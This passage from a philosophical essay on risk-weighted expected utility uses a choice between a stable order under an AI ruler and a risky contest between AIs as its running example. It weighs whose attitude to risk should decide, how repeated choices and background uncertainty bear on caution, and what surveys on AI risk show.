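| Only in the stable order | −2.8 | 0 | 4 | Contest |
| In both | −2.8 | 0 | −5.5 | Extinction |

A risk-averse society ranks extinction first only when both futures carry a serious risk of something worse. A risk-neutral society would choose the contest in all three cases.

Even in the last case, society could make one of the futures less dangerous instead of ending both. If it reduced the chance of −100 under the AI ruler from 10 percent to below 8.7 percent, and raised the chance of 20 by the same amount, the stable order would be better than extinction. At 5 percent the stable order would be worth 8.3. A cautious society that fears permanent misery therefore has a strong reason to limit what any future ruler could do to people, and it can do so before it knows whether the stable order or the contest will come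 about.

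## Whose attitude to risk should decide

A few officials or company executives may end up choosing for everyone else between the stable order and the contest. Even if everyone agreed on the welfare scores and probabilities, a risk-neutral decision-maker would choose the contest and a cautious one might choose the stable order. The people who had to live with the result could reasonably ask why somebody else's attitude to risk settled the matter.

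Buchak proposed a Risk Principle for choices on behalf of one other person. We should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". "Within reason" excludes attitudes that are consistent but too extreme to be reasonable. Buchak's rough limit on reasonable caution corresponds to r(p) = p^2.6, which would make the contest worth about −10.5. A decision-maker who knew nothing about other people's attitudes and applied the principle to all of them would therefore choose the stable order, even if they would gladly gamble with their own life.

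Buchak thinks we should treat other people's attitudes to risk differently from their tastes. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a good reason to buy chocolate for an acquaintance, even if a sizeable minority prefers vanilla. But if most people would accept a gamble and a sizeable minority would refuse it, Buchak thinks we shouldn't accept it for the acquaintance, who could fault us for exposing them to a risk they would have turned down. Because nobody knows future generations' attitudes to risk, Buchak argues that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. Mogensen explains that Buchak originally used this argument to support strong action on climate change.

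### Eight climbers on a rope

Pettigrew tests the principle on eight climbers who have roped themselves together. The leader reaches a dangerous stretch where one fall would drag everyone down and injure them badly. The weather leaves no time to consult the others. All eight agree on how good it would be to reach the summit, how bad an injury would be and how likely each is. But the leader knows that five would go on and three are cautious enough to turn back.

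Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, against the wishes of the majority. He concludes that cautious people should count for more when a decision could cause serious harm, but he considers Buchak's principle too strong. It would stop us from accepting a gamble for an acquaintance even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it. He also argues that a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are cautious enough to reject them. And caution needn't have priority if nobody can get hurt. Someone choosing a holiday for two may pick a city that could be good or wonderful over one that is sure to be very good, even if their companion would prefer the second.

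His revised principle applies only to choices that might harm people. The decision-maker should combine the attitudes of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the more cautious ones. A decision-maker who is unsure of someone's attitude should weigh each possibility by how likely it is, again leaning towards caution. If the decision-maker doesn't know which group of people will be affected, they should do this for each possible group and combine the results in the same way.

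Pettigrew leaves the exact method open, but suggests a weighted average of the individual risk functions:

r_G(p) = λ₁r₁(p) + λ₂r₂(p) + … + λₙrₙ(p).

Here the weights λ add up to 1, and more cautious people have larger weights. Suppose the summit is worth 100 to each climber, turning back 50 and injury 0, and the chance of reaching the summit is 60 percent. The five bolder climbers are risk-neutral and value going on at 60. The other three have r(p) = p² and value it at 36. With equal weights, going on is worth 51 to the group, so the leader should continue. If each cautious climber counts double, going on is worth 46.9, so the leader should turn back.

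The same method gives cautious people a lot of influence in the running example. The contest is worth 15 to a risk-neutral person and −5.5 to a cautious person with r(p) = p². If everyone counts equally, society should choose the stable order once more than about 24 percent of people are cautious in this way. If each cautious person counts double, 14 percent is enough.

### From cautious donors to everyone

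Pettigrew's four-future model favoured extinction only for donors who were cautious themselves. Under the revised principle, even a risk-neutral donor has to use the combined attitude of the people affected instead of their own. Pettigrew cites experiments suggesting that most people are cautious, and he expects future people to be cautious too. The combined attitude might then be cautious enough to favour extinction, whoever is donating. He calls this plausible but doesn't claim to have proved it.

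The average he suggests makes that conclusion hard to reach. When we average people's risk functions, an option's value is the average of its values under each person's function, with the same weights. In his model, a risk-neutral person judges a donation that hastens extinction to be more than 100 times as bad as someone with r(p) = p^1.5 judges it to be good. If everyone had one of these two attitudes, the cautious people would need more than 99 percent of the total weight for the average to favor the donation.

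Stronger caution barely changes this. If the cautious people were at Buchak's limit, they would still need nearly 98 percent of the weight. Even if each of them counted three times as much as a risk-neutral person, a risk-neutral minority of 7 percent would be enough to make survival the better choice. The experiments Pettigrew cites suggest that most people are cautious, but they don't show that almost everyone is.

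Averaging people's exponents instead of their functions could still support his conclusion. If half the population had an exponent of 1 and the other half an exponent of 2, the average would be 1.5, which favours extinction in his model. Averaging the functions for the same population favours survival by a wide margin. Without a reason to prefer one method, the claim that even risk-neutral people should favour extinction has little support.

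### Ann and Bob

Combining attitudes can also lead a decision-maker to override a preference that everyone shares. Pettigrew describes Ann, who is risk-neutral, and Bob, who is slightly cautious, with r(p) = p^1.4. Somebody has to choose between two options for them, and a fair coin determines the results:

| | A, heads | A, tails | B, heads | B, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | −8 | 1 | 1 |
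| Bob | 0 | 0 | 12 | −8 |
| Total | 12 | −8 | 13 | −7 |

Ann values A at 2 and B at 1, so she prefers A. Bob values A at 0. He values B at

−8 + 0.5^1.4 × 20 ≈ −0.42,

so he prefers A as well. Yet B gives them a higher total than A whichever way the coin lands. Anyone who aims only to maximise total welfare will choose B, although both of the people affected would rather have A.

Choosing B violates the ex ante Pareto principle, under which it's never right to choose one option if, before anyone knows how things will turn out, everyone affected prefers another. Pettigrew accepts the violation but denies that it counts against REU. If the aim is to maximise total welfare, expected utility theory also favours B, as would any plausible decision rule, because B is certain to produce more welfare.

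He says the conflict arises because people may differ in their attitudes to risk, and he credits the philosopher Simon Blessenohl with a more general result. The conflict requires only two prospects that two people rank in opposite orders. In this example, Ann prefers the gamble to a sure 1, and Bob prefers a sure 0 to the gamble. Option A gives Ann the gamble and Bob the sure 0. Option B swaps the two prospects and adds a point to the sure one, which isn't enough to change either person's preference but makes the total higher in every case. The opposite rankings could also come from different beliefs about the coin, so people who all maximise expected utility can face the same conflict if they reasonably disagree about probabilities.

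This problem doesn't arise if everyone shares the same fate. If each outcome of the contest would be equally good or bad for everybody, and everyone preferred the stable order given their own attitude to risk, then any weighted average of their attitudes would favour the stable order too. The problem can arise when an AI policy exposes different people to different gambles, for example if one country could stake its future on a contest while another lived under a ruler's protection. A planner who maximised the world's total welfare might then assign the gamble to the country that least wanted it.

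### Is there a duty to defer?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether we have much reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If someone's attitude is only a personal judgement about how to pursue their goals, as Buchak thinks, it isn't part of what is good for them. We could promote their interests without sharing that judgement, just as we can without sharing their other opinions.

If the attitude does reflect what is in a person's best interest, a different problem arises. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a choice between two policies for two people who have the same cautious attitude and the preferences that Allais described:

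| Chance | First policy: person 1 | First policy: person 2 | Second policy: person 1 | Second policy: person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Small benefit | Large benefit | Large benefit | Small benefit |
| 1% | Small benefit | Nothing | Nothing | Small benefit |
| 98% | Small benefit | Nothing | Small benefit | Nothing |

Suppose the small benefit is worth 1, the large one is worth 10, and both people have r(p) = p². Person 1 values the first policy at 1, because it guarantees the small benefit, and the second at 0.981. Person 2 values the first policy at 0.001, because it gives a 1 percent chance of the large benefit, and the second at 0.0004, because it gives a 2 percent chance of the small one. Both therefore prefer the first policy. But in every row, the two policies provide the same benefits and differ at most in who receives them. An impartial policymaker has no reason to care about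 that difference, and so should consider the policies equally good.

These four claims can't all be true: people's preferences about risk reflect their best interests; those preferences can be cautious in the way REU allows; a policy that is in everyone's best interest is better; and two policies with the same chances of the same patterns of benefits are equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh would give up the first claim, which removes one reason for adopting other people's attitudes. They acknowledge that someone could instead give up the last claim and require impartiality only between policies that offer people the same set of prospects. This weaker requirement would allow a policymaker to prefer the first policy, which gives one person a certainty and the other a long shot, to the second, which gives nobody a certainty.

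They make an exception for legal proxies and elected representatives. A government that represents its voters may therefore have to take their attitudes to risk into account, whether or not those attitudes reflect their interests. The exception doesn't obviously cover the executives of an AI company, and it doesn't require even a government to adopt the attitudes of foreigners or future people.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also see no principled reason to give cautious people extra weight. Doing so means taking the complaint that we were too bold more seriously than the complaint that we were too timid. We could instead give every reasonable attitude equal weight, or rank one option above another only if it is better under every reasonable attitude. In the running example, the second approach would leave the stable order and the contest unranked, because both risk neutrality and caution are reasonable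 attitudes on Buchak's account.

The main support for extra weight for caution is the intuition that the lead climber should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer a simpler explanation for it, that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explanation also fits cases in which extra weight for caution gives odd results. A doctor may perform a risky operation that is beneficial on average if the patient agrees to it, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. We may also give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew can allow the raffle ticket only because he restricts his principle to choices that might cause harm. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue only that a duty to avoid harm without consent explains the intuitions better, and don't insist that there really is such a duty.

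Such a duty would help less in choosing an AI future. The climbers can all get home safely if they turn back, but the stable order would harm people by permanently taking away their power, and nobody has consented to that either. In the running example, the stable order would be the less harmful choice eight times in ten, but a person who would have flourished could still complain about losing that chance. The best way to respect consent might be to ask people before either future becomes unavoidable.

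### Attitudes that depend on the choice

Future people can't give consent, and the decision could affect which people will exist and how they feel about risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh illustrate the difficulty with someone deciding when to have a child. A child born in the parent's turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in the parent's stable thirties, would be sure of a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk.

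We can score the very happy life at 100, the satisfactory one at 50 and the very unhappy one at 0. If the cautious child has r(p) = p² and the bold one has r(p) = √p, they value the gamble at 25 and about 71 respectively. A parent who has the cautious child should therefore have chosen the sure 50, and a parent who has the bold child should have chosen the gamble, so whatever the parent does turns out to be wrong by the attitude of the child they have.

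The usual remedy is to judge each option by the attitude that would exist if the parent chose it. The parent then compares 25 for the gamble with 50 for the satisfactory life, and waits. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this remedy fails in a second case, where the child faces the same even-chance gamble wherever the parent lives. A quiet suburb would make the child's life slightly better, say by 2 points, and make the child cautious, while a hectic city would make the child bold. Judged by the attitude each place would produce, the suburb is worth 27 and the city about 71, so the parent would have to choose the city, even though the child would have the same chances of slightly worse lives there.

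Something similar could happen with AI. A ruler that controlled schools and the media might raise cautious generations who approved of the stable order, while the survivors of a contest might be people who liked taking risks. People in each future would then judge it good by their own standards, so their approval would be little help in choosing between the two.

Pettigrew anticipates some of this difficulty. He suggests that if we would reject a risk on behalf of each population that might exist, we should also reject it when we don't know which one will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be cautious overall, and add that the same puzzles arise even if all of them are cautious but some more so than others.

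### People who might never exist

Mogensen raises a problem that remains even if everyone has the same attitude to risk. There are two ways to combine people's welfare under uncertainty. We can add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply the risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does. Or we can use each person's own risk function to work out what the gamble is worth to them, and then add up those values. Given a fixed population and agreed probabilities, the two methods give the same answer without caution, but can give different answers with it.

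Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes supports the second method. In a case with the same structure as the two policies above, the first method treats the options as equal because their totals are always equal. A decision-maker could then choose the policy that both people like less. Doing so would replace those people's judgement about how to pursue their own good with another, which resembles paternalism. It may be harder to justify than ordinary paternalism, because the decision-maker doesn't claim to know better.

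Pettigrew replied that the only choice we need to justify to the people affected is our risk function, since morality and the evidence can settle the values and probabilities. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. If two people ask why they got a policy neither wanted, we could only answer that the totals were the same. That would be true whatever their attitudes were, so it doesn't show that we took them into account.

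However, the second method requires a value for each person in every outcome. Mogensen argues that someone who never exists in some outcomes has no level of welfare in them, so the gamble as a whole has no value for that person. This applies to almost everyone who might live after a contest between AIs, because extinction would prevent them from being born.

Some philosophers assign people who never exist a welfare of zero, which would solve the problem. Mogensen finds this incredible. He thinks somebody who doesn't exist can no more have a level of welfare than a height. Another option is to consider only people certain to exist. He thinks this is reasonable, but it would make respect for attitudes to risk largely irrelevant to the long-run future.

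A more ambitious solution is to value each possible population separately. We would first work out what the gamble is worth to each member of a population, assuming that this population exists, and add up the results. We would then apply the risk function again to the uncertainty about which population will exist. Mogensen uses an example from the philosopher Timothy Luke Williamson to show what goes wrong. Three states of the world are equally likely, and everyone has r(p) = p²:

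| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 in gamble G | State 3 in gamble H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Never exists | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Never exists | 1 |

The only difference is that in state 3, gamble H gives Csaba a life worth living. It is hard to see how that could make H worse for anyone.

In G, each state has a different population, so we add up the welfare in each one. The totals are 4, 10 and 10, which makes G worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. In H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the method treats them together. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. The total for all three is 5.25. State 1 is still worth 4, so H is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56, less than G.

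The value falls because the method counts Afryea and Beom-seok's personal risks against H but not against G, where their gains and losses balance out in the totals. Grouping outcomes and valuing each group first can change the answer under REU, but not under expected utility theory.

Mogensen knows of no principle that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when the population varies. This doesn't show that we should be risk-neutral about the long-run future, because a cautious planner can still apply a risk function to total welfare. But the planner can't justify that caution by saying that future people would want it. In a choice between the two AI futures, people already alive have the best claim to have their attitudes respected.

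### What people will accept

In principle, researchers could ask living people what risks they would take for the benefits of AI, and Australia's 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence comes close to doing so (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of the 933 respondents would refuse even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support delays of 50 years.

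These answers show strong opposition to AI risk but aren't a sound measure of risk aversion. Noetel's article summarises the questions without giving their exact wording, and people could understand "catastrophic" in very different ways. Suppose respondents expected to live another 40 years and thought a catastrophe would kill them at once. Someone who wanted only to maximise their expected lifespan would accept up to a one-in-three chance of death to gain 20 more years. A respondent who refused even a 1 percent chance because of caution alone would need a risk function of about p to the power 40, an exponent far above Buchak's limit of 2.6.

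Most of the people who refused probably had other reasons. They may care about their children and later generations, place little value on extra years of old age, or doubt that AI would deliver the benefits. Only 23 percent of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

The question about delay has a similar weakness. Cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points would add 1.8 years to the expected lifespan of someone with 40 years left. Even a risk-neutral person would support the delay if they valued getting advanced AI 10 years sooner less than those 1.8 years. Age should matter too, since older people lose more by waiting in Bostrom's models, but the overall percentages can't show whether older respondents answered differently.

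Several American polls from 2026 measure worry rather than the risks people would accept:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
- The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk.
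- In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 8 in 10 also wanted to keep AI under human control.

The last result may reflect welfare scores more than caution. People who highly value human control would give the stable order a low score, and might therefore prefer the contest even if they disliked risk.

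A better survey would describe the catastrophe and the benefits precisely and give each person several choices with different probabilities, including pairs like Allais's. Researchers could then start to separate dislike of risk from low expectations of AI. They could also ask whether a government choosing for everybody should use the respondent's own attitude to risk or a more cautious one. In the running example, whether 10 percent or 50 percent of people were cautious would matter a great deal, and we can't determine from any poll described here which figure is closer.

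## Whether caution survives repeated choices and background uncertainty

Some philosophers argue that, because luck evens out over many gambles, a cautious person who plans ahead should choose almost exactly as a risk-neutral one does. Another argument supports a similar conclusion about a single choice, on the grounds that we know so little about the value of the rest of the world. If either argument applies to the choice between the two AI futures, a society with the running example's scores and probabilities has much less reason to prefer the stable order.

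### One bet or a hundred

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but was willing to take a hundred such bets. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, explains how REU allows both answers. The table assumes that r(p) = p² and that each dollar matters equally.

| Number of bets | Expected gain | Value under REU | Value per bet |
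|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $500 | $236 | $24 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,155 | $42 |

(Thoma's figure for a hundred bets, $4,004.56, is slightly below the exact sum.)

Under this risk function, a gamble's value is the average of the worse result from two independent plays. When the possible totals follow a bell curve, this value is about 0.56 standard deviations below the expected total. A hundred bets have a hundred times the expected gain of one bet but only ten times the standard deviation, so caution lowers the value per bet by much less. As the series grows, the value per bet approaches the full expected gain of $50.

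Expected utility theory can't easily explain the colleague's answers. Samuelson proved that, under this theory, someone who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth the series could bring must also refuse the series.

Thoma argues that this apparent advantage of REU counts against it. People face risky choices all their lives, so every bet is part of a series. Her argument assumes that people make a plan for the whole series and stick to it, which theorists call resolute choice. It also assumes that they judge each decision as they would if they considered all the decisions in their lives together. A cautious person who meets both conditions accepts nearly every small favourable bet, so their caution doesn't show in these choices.

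The bets can be of different kinds. Suppose taking a risky train and eating lunch at an unreliable restaurant each have the same odds and stakes as Samuelson's bet. Someone with r(p) = p² who plans only two journeys to work would avoid the train. If they also planned one lunch, they would take the train both times and eat at the restaurant.

Defenders of REU can't easily drop resolute choice. Without it, the colleague would refuse the bet on each of a hundred days, yet would pay up to $4,155 in advance to be forced to accept them all. Buchak's reply about unwanted information also relied on people being able to keep to a plan. If defenders instead let people group their decisions however they like, accepting every bet, none or some could be rational under the same risk function. Thoma objects that the function would then no longer describe a steady attitude to risk.

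Thoma's conclusion covers small stakes. Zhao argues similarly about moral decisions in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, claiming that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a series of choices in which they always took the option with the highest expected moral value.

### What Wilkinson rejects

Wilkinson's reply in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* accepts much of this and proves part of it. If one option has a higher expected value than another, REU ranks it higher when the choice is repeated independently enough times, provided the risk function has no sudden jumps. The same can happen with a one-off choice if enough other risky choices follow it. Wilkinson calls resolute choice controversial, but his reply doesn't depend on rejecting it, because he finds that two rival rules for planning also often bring REU into agreement with expected value.

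He does reject the assumption that real series of choices are long enough. In his example, a donor can pay for surgery that cures one person of blindness or take a 1 percent chance of curing 101 people. The gamble's expected value is slightly higher, at 1.01 cures against 1. A donor whose utility is the square root of the number of cures would have to repeat the choice more than 2,540 times before preferring the gamble.

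For r(p) = p², Wilkinson says REU switches to favoring the gamble after 11 repetitions, which is far too few. Eleven gambles still leave a 90 percent chance of curing nobody, and under REU the series is worth about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 for the surgery. The switch comes after roughly 320,000 repetitions. The correction strengthens his point, since no donor makes that many choices.

Some cautious societies would never switch. The society with the CARA curve would value each contest at about 0.06 however many there were, because past wins and losses don't affect its next choice, and it would choose the stable order every time. Repetition doesn't change the value of a contest under alpha-maximin either. Expected values add up under each probability assignment, so with α = 1/4 each contest would still be worth 8.75. REU with a convex risk function also still prefers the safer of two options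 with equal expected values.

Wilkinson also argues that a theory can be a real alternative to risk neutrality even if the two agree about small gambles. Some of the most important decisions are rare, such as Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody would reject utilitarianism just because it agreed with Kant's ethics about most everyday choices. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to discard REU altogether.

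His defence of everyday caution is weaker. He suggests that people who refuse small gambles, despite facing many of them, may have more extreme attitudes to risk than we thought. But to refuse a hundred of Samuelson's bets, someone would need a risk function of p to the power of well over 1,000, while Buchak's rough limit for a reasonable person is an exponent of about 2.6.

### A gamble that can end the series

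Suppose a planner with r(p) = p² has to choose the same option for several independent civilisations, each with the running example's odds. For one civilisation, the contest is worth −5.5 and the stable order 10. For 26, the contests are worth about 261 in total and the stable orders 260, so the planner gambles.

A single civilisation can't even out its luck over many choices in this way. Extinction ends all its choices, and the stable order takes away people's power to make any more important ones. Lasting misery would probably do the same. Only flourishing, which has a probability of 0.2, clearly leaves people with a long series of decisions ahead. Wilkinson notes that under the rival planning rules, people judge the last decision of their lives on its own, so caution applies to it in full. The choice between the two AI futures is close to a last decision.

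Even when a society might survive many rounds, the risk of extinction changes the arithmetic. Suppose that a policy has a 95 percent chance of making the future 10 percent better and a 5 percent chance of ending it. Its expected value is 1.045 times the value of doing nothing. With r(p) = p², it is worth

0.95² × 1.1 = 0.993

times as much as doing nothing, so a cautious society narrowly refuses. Over a hundred rounds the expected value grows to about 82 times the starting value, but the chance of surviving them all is only 0.6 percent. REU values the whole series at 0.993 to the power 100, or about 0.48. The society is now more opposed to the gamble than before, because later successes can't make up for an extinction that has already happened.

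The contest is also very large compared with ordinary decisions. A society with r(p) = p² would choose it if independent background risks had a combined standard deviation of about 110 points. Around 12,000 further gambles, each moving the score up or down by 1 point, would be enough. But extinction would prevent most of those gambles, so the background risks would have to be ones that this choice can't affect, such as uncertainty about what happens on distant planets.

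### Stochastic dominance

The background-uncertainty argument relies on the principle that one should never choose a stochastically dominated option. Even very cautious decision rules satisfy this principle. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given score and more likely to reach some scores, as in Greaves and colleagues' coin-toss example. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) gives an example in which one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying at least $2, even though it turns out worse if the coin lands heads.

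The other ticket is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, so there is no good reason to choose the heads ticket. Expected utility theory forbids choosing a dominated option if the utility function is increasing, and so does REU if the risk function always rises.

Neither AI future dominates the other when we consider them alone, because the contest is more likely to score at least 50 but the stable order is more likely to score at least 5. Tarsney and three economists independently discovered that one option can come to dominate the other when we add everything else of value in the world.

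### How the background can create dominance

Tarsney imagines a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Suppose the agent cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what that total will be. For any target total, the gamble causes the world to reach it if the rest of the world falls short by no more than two lives and the gamble succeeds. It causes the world to miss the target if the rest of the world would have reached it with less than one life to spare and the gamble fails. Success and failure are equally likely, but the range in which the gamble helps is twice as wide as the range in which it does harm.

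The gamble therefore dominates doing nothing unless the background is much more likely to fall in the narrower range. It dominates if the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a span of three lives. This condition requires a widely spread background whose extreme values don't become improbable too quickly. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides, meets the condition if it is wide enough. A bell curve of any width fails because its tails fall off ever faster.

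Even fairly modest background uncertainty can greatly limit the effect of caution. In another of Tarsney's examples, the background follows a Laplace distribution, and the agent is 95 percent sure that it lies within 500 lives of its central value. A gamble has a 50 percent chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving two lives. A risk-neutral agent accepts if the chance of saving them is above 25 percent. The gamble becomes dominant at about 25.2 percent, so caution can affect the choice only between those two figures.

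There is more room for caution when the gamble is unlikely to succeed. If success would save 2,000 lives instead of two, a risk-neutral agent accepts at a 0.025 percent chance of success, but the gamble becomes dominant only at about 0.3 percent. Tarsney proves that for any background uncertainty, some probabilities are too small to make a gamble dominant, however large the benefit. He welcomes this result because it lets people refuse a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit.

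Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give an exact condition for choosing between a gamble and a sure thing. They measure the background by its exponential size, S. If g is the background's probability density and g′ its slope, then S is 1 divided by the largest value of g′/g. A larger S means that very bad totals become improbable more slowly. They measure the gamble by its riskiness, R, which is the number that solves

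E[exp(−X/R)] = 1,

where X is the gain or loss compared with the sure thing. Their theorem says that a gamble with a positive expected gain is dominant if R is no greater than S.

For an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, R is about 110. Anyone whose wealth follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least $156 should therefore accept the bet, whatever their attitude to risk. An investor with $100,000 in an American share index fund faces a standard deviation of about $1,000 a day. Yet in a study that Mu and colleagues cite, 71 percent of a bank's wealthy clients turned down a hypothetical bet to win $550 or lose $500. Mu and colleagues conclude that such people either violate dominance or consider the bet in isolation.

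### Is the contest small enough?

Compared with the stable order, the contest has a 0.2 chance of gaining 90 points, a 0.7 chance of losing 10 and a 0.1 chance of losing 60. Its riskiness is about 186. The society with a CARA curve switched to the contest at the same value, because both calculations find the curve that rates the two options equally.

The contest therefore dominates the stable order if the rest of the world's value has an exponential size of at least 186 points. For a Laplace distribution, that requires a standard deviation of at least about 263 points, more than two and a half times the gap between extinction and flourishing. The requirement rises sharply if the contest's advantage shrinks. If the chance of flourishing were 16 percent and the chance of extinction 74 percent, the contest's riskiness, and therefore the required exponential size, would be about 850 points.

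Nothing in human history provides that much uncertainty. If flourishing means ten billion people living good lives for a million years, one point is worth 100 trillion years of good life. About 100 billion people have ever lived. Even if each lived for 50 years, their lives would add up to a twentieth of a point. Wild animals could add far more, since they vastly outnumber people. But humanity's future can't count as background uncertainty, because it depends on the choice.

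Distant civilisations could easily create enough background uncertainty. Tarsney points out that the observable universe contains at least 200 billion galaxies, that the whole Universe is many times larger, and that nobody knows an upper limit on its size. Under one prior that cosmologists have proposed, the probability of very large universes falls with size much more slowly than it would under a Laplace distribution. If life elsewhere might be good or bad on average, the uncertainty about its total value could dwarf anything that happens to humanity.

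If seven other civilisations were already in independent contests like ours, a moderately cautious society with r(p) = p² that cared equally about them all would choose the contest too. But seven contests have a limited worst case, and Mu and colleagues show that no bounded background can create dominance, because a gamble that might lose something always makes the worst possible total worse. An extremely cautious society could therefore still refuse the contest.

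The chance that we are alone, meaning that nothing else of value exists, also matters. Suppose it is 1 percent, and the background otherwise follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1,000. If we are alone, the stable order is certain to reach a total of 10, while the contest has only a 20 percent chance. This lowers the contest's overall chance of reaching 10 by 0.8 percentage points, and the cases where we are not alone raise it by only about 0.2, so the contest no longer dominates. If the background is otherwise enormously uncertain, a society with r(p) = p² would still choose the contest, but only if the chance of being alone was below about 49 percent.

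Tarsney's argument also requires the background to be independent of the gamble's result. That is doubtful here, because the same facts about AI might determine how contests end everywhere. Suppose ten other civilisations' contests were certain to end as ours would. With r(p) = p², the stable order would be worth 15.5 points more than the contest, just as it is when we ignore the other civilisations. Our gamble would then make the worst case worse instead of being lost among unrelated risks.

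Ambiguity limits the argument further, because Tarsney assumes precise probabilities. An option with a lower expected value never dominates one with a higher expected value. Under the pessimistic assignment used earlier, the contest's expected value is 2.5, so no amount of background uncertainty could make it dominate a sure 10. A society with α = 1/4 could still choose the stable order.

An independent background never changes a CARA society's choice if the background's tails are thin enough for expected utility to be finite. If the tails are heavy enough to make the contest dominant, both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the theory can't compare them. Mu and colleagues explain that this is why the case doesn't contradict their theorem. Tarsney faces a related difficulty if the Universe is infinite, because there is no agreed way to compare infinite totals.

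A government may also reasonably care only about humanity, or only about its own citizens. The welfare scores then already include nearly everything that matters to it, and what happens in distant galaxies gives it no reason to gamble. The argument is strongest for people who want as much good as possible in the world as a whole.

Many longtermists have that aim, so background uncertainty is a serious problem for Pettigrew's argument that cautious longtermists should hasten extinction. In his model, the expected benefit of a donation to prevent extinction is about 100 times the expected harm. By Tarsney's theorem, the donation dominates doing nothing if the value of the rest of the Universe follows an independent Laplace distribution with an exponential size above about 4.3 × 10^18 happy years, which is less than half the value of Pettigrew's long and happy future. Even an extremely cautious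 longtermist who respected dominance would then have to prefer the donation.
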